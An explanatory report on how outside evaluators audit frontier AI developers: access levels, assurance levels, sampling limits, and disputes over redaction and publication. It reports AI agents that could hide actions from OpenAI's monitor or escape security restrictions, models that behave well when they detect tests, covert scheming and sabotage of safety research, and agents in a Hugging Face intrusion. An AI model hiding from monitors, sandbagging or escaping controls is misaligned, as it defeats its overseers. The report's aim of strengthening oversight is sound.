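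From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. Both flaws were in the software around the models, so an outsider who could only send questions to a model would probably not have found them.

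Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Their proposed scope covers four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model on purpose, for instance in a cyberattack
- a model behaving in ways nobody intended
- theft of a model or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

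A single audit could focus on one of these, as long as other audits covered the rest. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators working inside developers start smaller, by examining how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

A product can also change after an evaluator tests it. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 but couldn't verify the final version of them, so its findings were about earlier safeguards than the ones in public use. METR and Redwood had a similar problem because OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system while they studied it. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its live safeguards, but the two groups haven't checked the repairs. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading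 within days or weeks, so they want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

### From the public product to the training records

Researchers usually describe access to a model by how much of its internals they can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model requests and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which indicate the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further (fine-tuning).

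Black-box access can reveal more when the developer supplies special versions of the model. A model that refuses to discuss making a weapon may still contain the knowledge needed to make one. An evaluator who gets a version trained not to refuse can measure that knowledge, then test separately how well the safeguards prevent users from getting it. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before answering, and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's practices. METR could test the model directly but had to take the questionnaire answers largely on trust.

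A chain of thought can help an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is deliberately doing it badly, but not every evaluator gets to read it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The team had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about whether any poor work by GPT-5 was deliberate.

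Internal access matters most for rare behaviour. A harmful answer that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts may never appear in a sample of outputs, but log-probabilities can show that the model assigns it some probability. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't, and it gives a better idea of what a thief could do with a stolen model.

| What the evaluator can examine | What it can support | What remains open |
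|---|---|---|
| The public product | The product showed a particular flaw | What the model can do without safeguards, and what happened before release |
| An unreleased model, by its outputs | The model can do a dangerous task, or failed under these tests | Whether better methods would have succeeded |
| Chains of thought | Whether the model's stated reasoning fits its behaviour | Whether the stated reasoning is complete |
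| Log-probabilities and other limited internals | Better estimates of rare outputs | Behaviour in situations nobody tried |
| Full internals and fine-tuning | A stronger claim that an ability is absent | How staff use and control the model |
| Training records and earlier versions | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour | Problems in runs the company didn't show |
| Monitoring systems and logs of internal use | Whether the company would notice misconduct | Activity that the logs don't cover |
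| Staff interviews and records of decisions | Whether the company follows its own rules | What people won't say or didn't write down |

Time also limits what auditors can examine. Charnock and colleagues found that arrangements ranged from no time before release to more than 20 working days. They report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer evaluation lets a team design tests for the particular model, notice when one has gone wrong and run it again. This can also help the developer, since a badly built test can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

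### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell whether an audit was a quick test or a deep investigation. At higher levels, the auditor examines more of the company and takes less on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything that matters. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and trials to make them feasible.

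"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, describes AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the peak of current practice. It advises frontier developers in general to begin with AAL-1, and wants the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Since even the best audits at the time were at AAL-1, nobody outside a developer had a conclusion they could rely on if the developer was determined to mislead the auditor. For example, a company could supply a better-behaved model than the one it used internally, and an AAL-1 auditor might not be able to tell.

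The scale is a useful warning, but it combines scope and depth in one number, so some audits are hard to place. When METR and Redwood read OpenAI's monitoring code, they went deeper than most AAL-1 work but looked at only one part of the company. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by rating access alone, with three Access Levels that run from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. An evaluator with the highest level could still know nothing about the company's management, so a reader would also need a plain statement of scope.

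### A thousand tests without a failure

Good access doesn't remove the limits of sampling. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 requests and it handles every one safely. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is

(1 − p)^1000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the evaluator can't tell from this test. If the model serves 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures a day.

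If a model completes a set of trials without a failure, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. To show that a model handling 10 million requests a day fails no more than ten times a day, or once in a million requests, an evaluator would need about 3 million trials without a failure. That may be practical for short questions, but if each trial is a task that takes an AI agent an hour, the trials would take more than 340 years of combined running time.

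The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will get in use. Real users include people who try hundreds of ways round a safeguard and keep the one that works, so auditors can learn little about them from a random sample of polite requests. The format of a test matters too. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots answering a user. Such tests may miss what the same model does as an agent with tools and hours to work.

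Models that can detect tests weaken the assumption further. If a model always behaves well when it detects a test, and it detects 90% of them, only about 100 of the evaluator's 1,000 trials show how it behaves otherwise. The 95% limit then rises to about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day. If the model detects every test, even a million clean trials set no limit.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Special training cut the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models may have become better at recognising evaluations, which could explain some of the improvement.

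Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or read a model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects it is being tested. They can also study records of the model's ordinary work, where there was no test to recognise. Only the developer has those records, which is one of the best arguments for giving evaluators internal access.

### The promise of employee-level access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for placing outside evaluators within AI companies as a first step towards controlling the speed of development. Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo welcomed the commitments but warned that they might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings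 had little influence on the company's decisions.

Ordinary employees presumably don't see everything, so neither company can have meant that an evaluator would. METR suggested a sensible benchmark in October. According to Mother Jones, METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions typically has.

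OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first agreements under its programme on 16 November. The four assessors have different subjects and terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models and earlier versions, code, training data and results, monitoring records, some staff | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
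| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | One run, with a broader study of monitoring not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety arguments, some staff | Six weeks, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
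| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assessment examines reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. thezvi quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within the chosen run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But the assessment wouldn't cover a different run, even if that run produced a worse model.

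Apollo's project is the most ambitious. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training didn't give the model a reason to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests don't find that it tends to do so.
3. It has never tried to during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about subversion.

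Apollo's team will assess these claims during its four months at OpenAI. Checking the first claim requires training data and records of what was rewarded, and OpenAI has agreed to provide relevant examples of both. The third claim is much harder to establish because it includes the word "never". Apollo would need records of every relevant model over the whole period of its use, or at least a sample that Apollo had chosen itself. If it assessed only certain models and periods, it could disprove the claim by finding one attempt, but finding none would not prove the claim.

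On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn which of the four claims it couldn't settle.

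### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' objections

OpenAI says its arrangements are a first phase, designed to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. ITPro quotes the company as saying that access to internal resources helps assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI also argues that different investigations need different arrangements, since some require long work on site and others mainly test products. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

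Access to the records of an unfinished training run is far more than evaluators could have expected a year earlier. Transluce's work also fills a gap, because outsiders usually see the scores from a developer's own tests without knowing whether the tests were good.

But the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that of employees. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read internal Slack messages. She said outsiders learn from employees what they have missed. An evaluator who can't search the messages or talk freely with staff has to know in advance what to ask for, which makes it much harder to find problems that nobody has reported.

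Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, calls METR's assignment "extremely narrow", though he considers the projects reasonable as a first step. Mowshowitz objects more broadly that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An employee can notice when managers skip a required test. The November assessors might too, since they will examine models, monitoring and test quality, but none of them is assigned to look for such lapses. The four projects together still look incomplete by the standard of AAL-2, which calls for a broader view of company-level risk.

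Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, recalls outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's public promise, and says nobody had a good answer. He is in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his main point, since they let OpenAI choose the models and the approved staff for Transluce's and Apollo's work.

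If a company chooses which records an evaluator sees, the selection can mislead the evaluator even if every record is genuine. Suppose a company has records from 20 training runs, and serious misbehaviour occurred in two of them. An evaluator who picks five runs at random has about a 45% chance of including at least one of the two. If the company picks the five, the chance could be zero, even if nobody intends to deceive, because staff might offer the runs with the tidiest records.

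### Secrecy, security and the proposed answers

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model or study its safety filters learns how to defeat the filters, and criminals could use that knowledge if it leaked. Analysing enough log-probabilities can even reveal a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Hackers have stolen a key to METR's account for public models, so concerns about evaluators' security are realistic. Hosting evaluators also takes staff time, often from the people who know most about the company's safety systems.

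Other industries handle comparable secrets with ordinary precautions. Inspectors can read documents in a secure room and use accounts that expire and log every file they open. Companies can screen inspectors and sign confidentiality agreements with them. Developers can also let evaluators run deep tests through a controlled interface without giving them a copy of the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on site and under stricter terms.

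During the METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. The researchers still found important flaws in three weeks. Their experience makes it hard to argue that security rules out access to code and staff, though two visitors are much easier to supervise than several permanent teams.

The more technical solutions are less ready. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where an evaluator can analyse data without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues say such tools need to become more efficient at large computations and easier to run before developers can rely on them at scale. Brundage and colleagues also propose having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. These summaries might help an auditor decide where to look, but they are a weak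 substitute for reading the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, said the AI agents they used often left out key details.

The principle of least privilege, a common security rule, conflicts directly with the purpose of an audit. It limits people to the information they need for their work, but an auditor often can't say which records are necessary before seeing what exists, and the company has an interest in which records are considered necessary. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable, but Apollo may have no way to tell why a particular file is missing.

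Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is a partial remedy. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety decisions. OpenAI currently makes the final decision on each request, so the right of appeal would be stronger if the committee could order the company to hand over the material.

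## What is lost between an auditor's findings and the published report?

An evaluator may learn a great deal while working inside a developer and still tell the public very little. Most people who rely on its work will see neither the evidence nor the full report, only a summary or one sentence in the developer's announcement. Each shorter version leaves out information that would help them judge the result, sometimes to protect a real secret and sometimes only to save space or make the findings sound better.

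### Five versions of one finding

The evaluator turns raw evidence, such as test transcripts, scores and interview notes, into a full report for the people who must fix any problems. Brundage and colleagues propose also giving the full, unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, though busy directors may read only a shorter version. The public gets a summary or a redacted copy. The developer then gives its own account, often in a system card, the document it publishes about a new model.

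Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block at least 99% of attempts to get detailed help with a biological weapon. Three outside specialists test the claim for five days, making 80 attempts a day on the finished product. They ask for the developer's monitoring records and don't get them. No attempt succeeds in the first four days. On the fifth day they find they can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, and three attempts succeed. Two of the specialists still think the safeguards are good enough. The third expects that a few more days would have produced many more successes.

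| Version | What its readers learn | What they no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | All 400 attempts, in order | Nothing is missing |
| Full report | Three successes, all on the last day and with one technique. No monitoring records. One specialist disagrees | The wording of most attempts |
| Board version | Three successes in 400 attempts over five days, with "some differences of view" | The timing, the technique and the refused records |
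| Public summary | Outside experts found that the safeguards blocked more than 99% of attempts | The number of attempts, the time spent and the disagreement |
| Developer's announcement | The model passed independent safety testing | What the experts tested, and what counted as a pass |

Nobody in this example has lied, but whether the product passes depends on which attempts are counted. Three successes in 400 attempts is a failure rate of 0.75%, which is within the developer's claim. All three came in the last day's 80 attempts, a rate of 3.75%, which is well outside it. The last day's rate is the one that applies to a malicious user who knows the technique.

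The sample is also too small to prove the claim. Even if all 400 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.9%, with 95% confidence.

Suppose a second developer makes the same claim. Its evaluator spends eight weeks testing, reads the monitoring records, makes 4,000 attempts with every technique it can find, and never succeeds. On the same assumptions, the upper limit on this product's failure rate is about 0.075%, roughly 25 times lower than the first product's. Both developers announce that they passed independent safety testing. A customer can't tell the two results apart, so the second developer gets no credit for allowing the harder test and has less reason to allow one next time.

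### How much detail goes missing in practice

Even a single published score can be hard to interpret. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the publisher left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the outside party supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developer never did.

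For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result, so readers could rarely check one report against another. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on the MATH benchmark was its accuracy on the advanced part of one version of the benchmark. These findings concern benchmark scores rather than audits, but an audit's summary often relies on such scores.

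Apollo Research's public list of its evaluations gives a line or so to each result. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo reports near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, better than human baselines. The entry doesn't include the number of tasks or how long the humans had. The list also records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If evaluators listed only completed work, readers wouldn't know about the cases where they felt unable to reach a view.

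Who writes the public version also varies. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers which arrangements applied to outside evaluators. The least restrictive let evaluators publish without approval once the model was released. Others let the company review the text first, and in some the company published the findings. OpenAI says it values outside assessors partly as protection against "self-confirmation", but that protection is weaker when the only public account of their findings comes from the developer.

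### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face produced an unusually full record of how a developer's terms can affect a report. The investigators faced an auditor's problems of scope, evidence and publication, although their work was not strictly an audit because they weren't checking OpenAI against set criteria. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they dealt with each problem.

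OpenAI chose the period the investigators would examine, 26 June to 13 July. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, which Redwood Research lists in its version of the report. Six closely resembled questions the investigators had proposed earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question was fair, because many of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible, but the answer could also shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

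The agreement left out several questions that an outsider might think more important:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how well OpenAI had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another

OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either matter.

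The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After their first visit, on 29 to 31 July, they wrote a report in which they raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify these points. In their second report, they still noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August, which brought the total to six days.

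For the first two visits, the auditors had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Allowing for overlap, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all. They then took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

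If the work had stopped after two days, the report would have been based on less than a quarter of these transcripts. That smaller set would also have been a poor guide to what the other agents were doing, because OpenAI had found it by searching for signs of intrusion. The late transcripts gave the investigators more examples and a reason to believe that they had seen nearly everything. They credit OpenAI with sharing the extra data and describe its openness as a good precedent.

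The team also couldn't run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated, and had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took OpenAI's word that it hadn't redacted the transcripts, although they saw no sign that it had. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI removed from the report

METR and Redwood secured the right to describe the broad scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe what was removed. The investigators state on the first page that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

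The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' own reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty for intellectual property reasons, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Exact wording matters when judging whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong, and the brackets at least show readers which evidence is in the agent's own words.

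OpenAI also removed some quantitative details and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The first-page statement that nothing important is missing covers only information important to the investigators' conclusions, and the agreed questions didn't include how the behaviour arose in training. So OpenAI could cut training details that would matter a great deal to someone trying to prevent another attack, and the statement would still be true.

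Changes of wording or order are harder to see than redactions. Wijk and colleagues say they made corrections after OpenAI's comments, and also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The corrections may have made the report more accurate. But moving a finding from the first page to the fortieth, or replacing "serious" with "notable", changes the emphasis, and readers of the published report can't tell that it happened. An auditor could address this by keeping every draft and comment and giving them to the board or a regulator with the final report.

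The investigators say their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in also affected this editing. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

OpenAI wrote a separate report, using some of the investigators' work. The investigators didn't see it before publication and hadn't agreed to check its claims, so their involvement shouldn't be taken as an endorsement of OpenAI's account. Writing personally in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, one investigator also called the incident a major warning shot, and noted that colleagues and employers might not agree. It is reasonable to publish an opinion separately when a joint report can't include it, but readers of the joint report may never find the article.

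### A 61-page report and its public summary

METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system found several weaknesses. According to CNA, OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. They published the summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended.

OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from that summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

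Security is a good reason to keep the 61 pages private, but it doesn't justify secrecy about the redactions. Readers of the Hugging Face report know that OpenAI made cuts and roughly what they concerned. When reviewers can't disclose redactions, readers can't assume that a report that mentions no redactions has none.

### Corrections, secrets and conclusions

A developer should normally see a report before publication, because the people who built the system are the most likely to notice if an evaluator has misread a log or tested the wrong version of a model. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. In practice, this means the company supplies evidence of the mistake and the evaluator decides whether to change the text.

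A request to protect a secret is different, because the sentence in question is true. In the invented weapons test, the developer could fairly ask the specialists not to describe how they split up a dangerous request. But it would be suppressing a conclusion if it also used secrecy as a reason to remove the fact that all three successes came on the last day. The specialists could report the timing and say that they were withholding the technique. If a cut would make a careful reader think the product safer, the evaluator should restore the point in other words, or at least say that something important is missing.

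Most of the redactions METR has described look like ordinary secrecy. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was cut from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that a review leading to such cuts was reasonable for a public document that METR hadn't intended as robust formal oversight.

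A cut to another METR report is harder to classify. METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI used to assess its gpt-oss models and recommended clearer criteria for the company's risk thresholds. To show how OpenAI had followed up, METR compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR agreed, told readers about the change and said its conclusions were the same.

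OpenAI's rule is understandable, since companies would share fewer drafts if auditors published what had changed. But the comparison was evidence of how OpenAI responds to criticism, and without it readers have less evidence for judging METR's conclusion. Nothing in METR's description suggests that publishing the comparison would have helped anyone misuse a model.

An auditor can better assess the effect of redactions if it sees the report both with and without them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report. An auditor with this access can tell the public whether the redactions weaken the report's argument without revealing the redacted material.

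Some of the missing information belongs to the evaluator. On the forum LessWrong, Buck of Redwood Research uses the term "evidence-laundering" for turning private evidence into public conclusions, though he says he doesn't mean it as a criticism. He applies the term when a conclusion depends on facts that the report doesn't state, and he distinguishes the company's secrets from the evaluator's. For example, evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities often keep their questions private, which prevents models from learning the answers in training.

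Evaluators can also hide which company a finding concerns. METR prepared private material before it published its 2026 risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Buck notes that METR deliberately made the four companies hard to compare. Companies will probably share more if the public can't rank them, but the report gives little help to a customer who wants to know which company is safest.

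Buck also asks what an assessor should conclude when a developer withholds evidence. If the assessor makes its best guess, a developer that is doing worse than the assessor would guess gains by withholding evidence. If the assessor assumes the worst, its ratings may be wrong, and the developer can tell its own staff that the outsiders don't know what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. It is probably better for the assessor to publish its best guess and say separately how much of it depends on evidence the developer refused to provide.

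### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. One of the two said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

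Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learn how its models work and the two sides get to know each other.

New evaluators probably make more mistakes, and a right to comment would let Anthropic point out those mistakes. A right to approve would also let it block a correct report. That right applies to new evaluators, who are the least able to resist because they have no reputation yet and may badly want a second contract. Faculty hadn't settled how it would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, Anthropic could have a veto over the first reports from its own embedded programme.

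OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But in the pilot review of its monitoring system, METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions independently. That work began in July, so OpenAI may have changed its terms since.

Reuters also saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of firms they work with, but nearly everything worth reporting from an embedded evaluation comes from non-public information. If the contract treats all of it as confidential, the company has something close to a veto over publication, even without asking for editorial control. Another person with experience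 of such dealings told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo's published terms for its four months at OpenAI are an example of a more careful agreement. As thezvi quotes them, Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

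This addresses much of the problem with the first-page statement in the Hugging Face report, because Apollo can discuss what readers have lost as well as whether its own conclusions still hold. It will sometimes be hard to show why OpenAI wants a cut, because a company that dislikes a finding can often point to something confidential in the evidence for it.

The terms for discussions with employees are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information based on these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can report this if the logs confirm it or OpenAI attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

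The rule has a sensible purpose, because one employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge. But interviews are most valuable when nobody kept a record, and in those cases Apollo depends on OpenAI's confirmation. To get an attestation, Apollo would presumably have to tell OpenAI what it had heard, and OpenAI might easily guess who said it because it chooses the interviewees. Employees who remember the October dismissals may say less as a result.

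According to thezvi, Transluce's agreement doesn't let it share results with the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally. ITPro quotes OpenAI's view that public reporting from independent assessments can give people "a clearer view" of how developers manage risk. The public most needs that view for internal models, since outsiders can't test them.

### What a report should contain

Several groups have tried to standardise reports so that less depends on negotiation. Brundage and colleagues propose a common structure for frontier AI audits. Audit Cards, proposed in 2025, focus on the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who did it and what access they had. STREAM, also from 2025, is a standard for presenting test results in developers' own model reports, starting with chemical and biological risks.

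The fourth template comes from governments. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests of AI models. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

| What readers need to know | Brundage and colleagues | Audit Cards | STREAM | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
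|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Financial ties, as a separate duty to disclose | Auditor's identity | No heading | No heading |
| What the work covered | Scope | Scope | Relevance to a particular threat | Purpose, what the test measures, and what it excludes |
| What the evaluator could examine | Level of assurance | Access to resources | No heading | No heading |
| How hard the evaluator tried | Reasoning | Methods | How testers drew out the model's abilities | Each change to the test procedure, and its effect |
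| What the evaluator found | Conclusions | No heading | The model's results and a baseline for comparison | How to track results |
| What the results mean | Reasoning and recommendations | No heading | Interpretation | Outside its scope |
| How the developer influenced the text | A chance to correct errors, as a separate safeguard | Integrity of the process, and review | No heading | No heading |

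The network's guidance is the most precise about how to run a test. Under it, evaluators who refine a test as they go should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. In the invented weapons test, that record would have included the discovery on the fifth day. It would also show whether an evaluator had tried ten versions of a test and reported only the most flattering one. But the guidance excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up much of the work METR and Apollo do for developers.

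STREAM would preserve the numbers but include little about the relationship between evaluator and developer, while Audit Cards would do roughly the reverse. None of the four templates has a separate heading for what the developer asked the evaluator to remove, although the Audit Cards entries on process and review could include it. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is a more natural place for this disclosure because it already covers their working conditions.

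Better reporting forms help only if evaluators fill them in. Reuel and colleagues point out that most proposed forms have not been put into practice, partly because each one makes evaluators repeat work they have already done for other documents. For the typical benchmark they examined, the available information covered about 11% of the fields on their own list. They therefore collect what they can automatically from existing sources. This works for test settings and scores, but only the evaluator can report which records the developer refused to provide or where the team disagreed.

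A public summary can include the most important of these facts and still be short. For the invented weapons test, the specialists could write:

> Three of us made 400 attempts in five days to get detailed weapons help from the finished product. Three attempts succeeded, all on the last day, with a technique we are withholding for security. The developer read a draft and asked us to remove it, and we agreed. We asked for monitoring records and did not receive them. Two of us think the safeguards are adequate. One expects that more time would have produced many more successes. Our sample is too small to confirm the developer's 99% claim.

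An attacker who read this would learn only that some technique works. The developer could still announce that its model had passed, but a customer could find out how narrowly it passed and how little it had been tested.

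## How do financial auditors report, and what carries over to AI?

Financial auditors have less room than AI evaluators to negotiate the wording of a report, because binding standards settle most of it. The American standard for a clean report, PCAOB's *AS 3101*, requires the auditor to address shareholders and the board and to begin with the opinion. The next section says that managers are responsible for the accounts and that the auditor planned the work to get reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material error or fraud. The auditor signs and dates the report and gives the year it began auditing the company, so readers can see how long the relationship has lasted.

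### The four opinions

The opinion takes one of four forms. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent of each for an AI developer that claims its monitoring catches misbehaving agents.

| Opinion | What a financial auditor concludes | What an AI auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or clean | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The monitoring works as claimed in all material respects |
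| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem, or except for what some missing evidence might have shown | The monitoring works as claimed, except that it doesn't cover one group of agents |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | The monitoring doesn't work as claimed |
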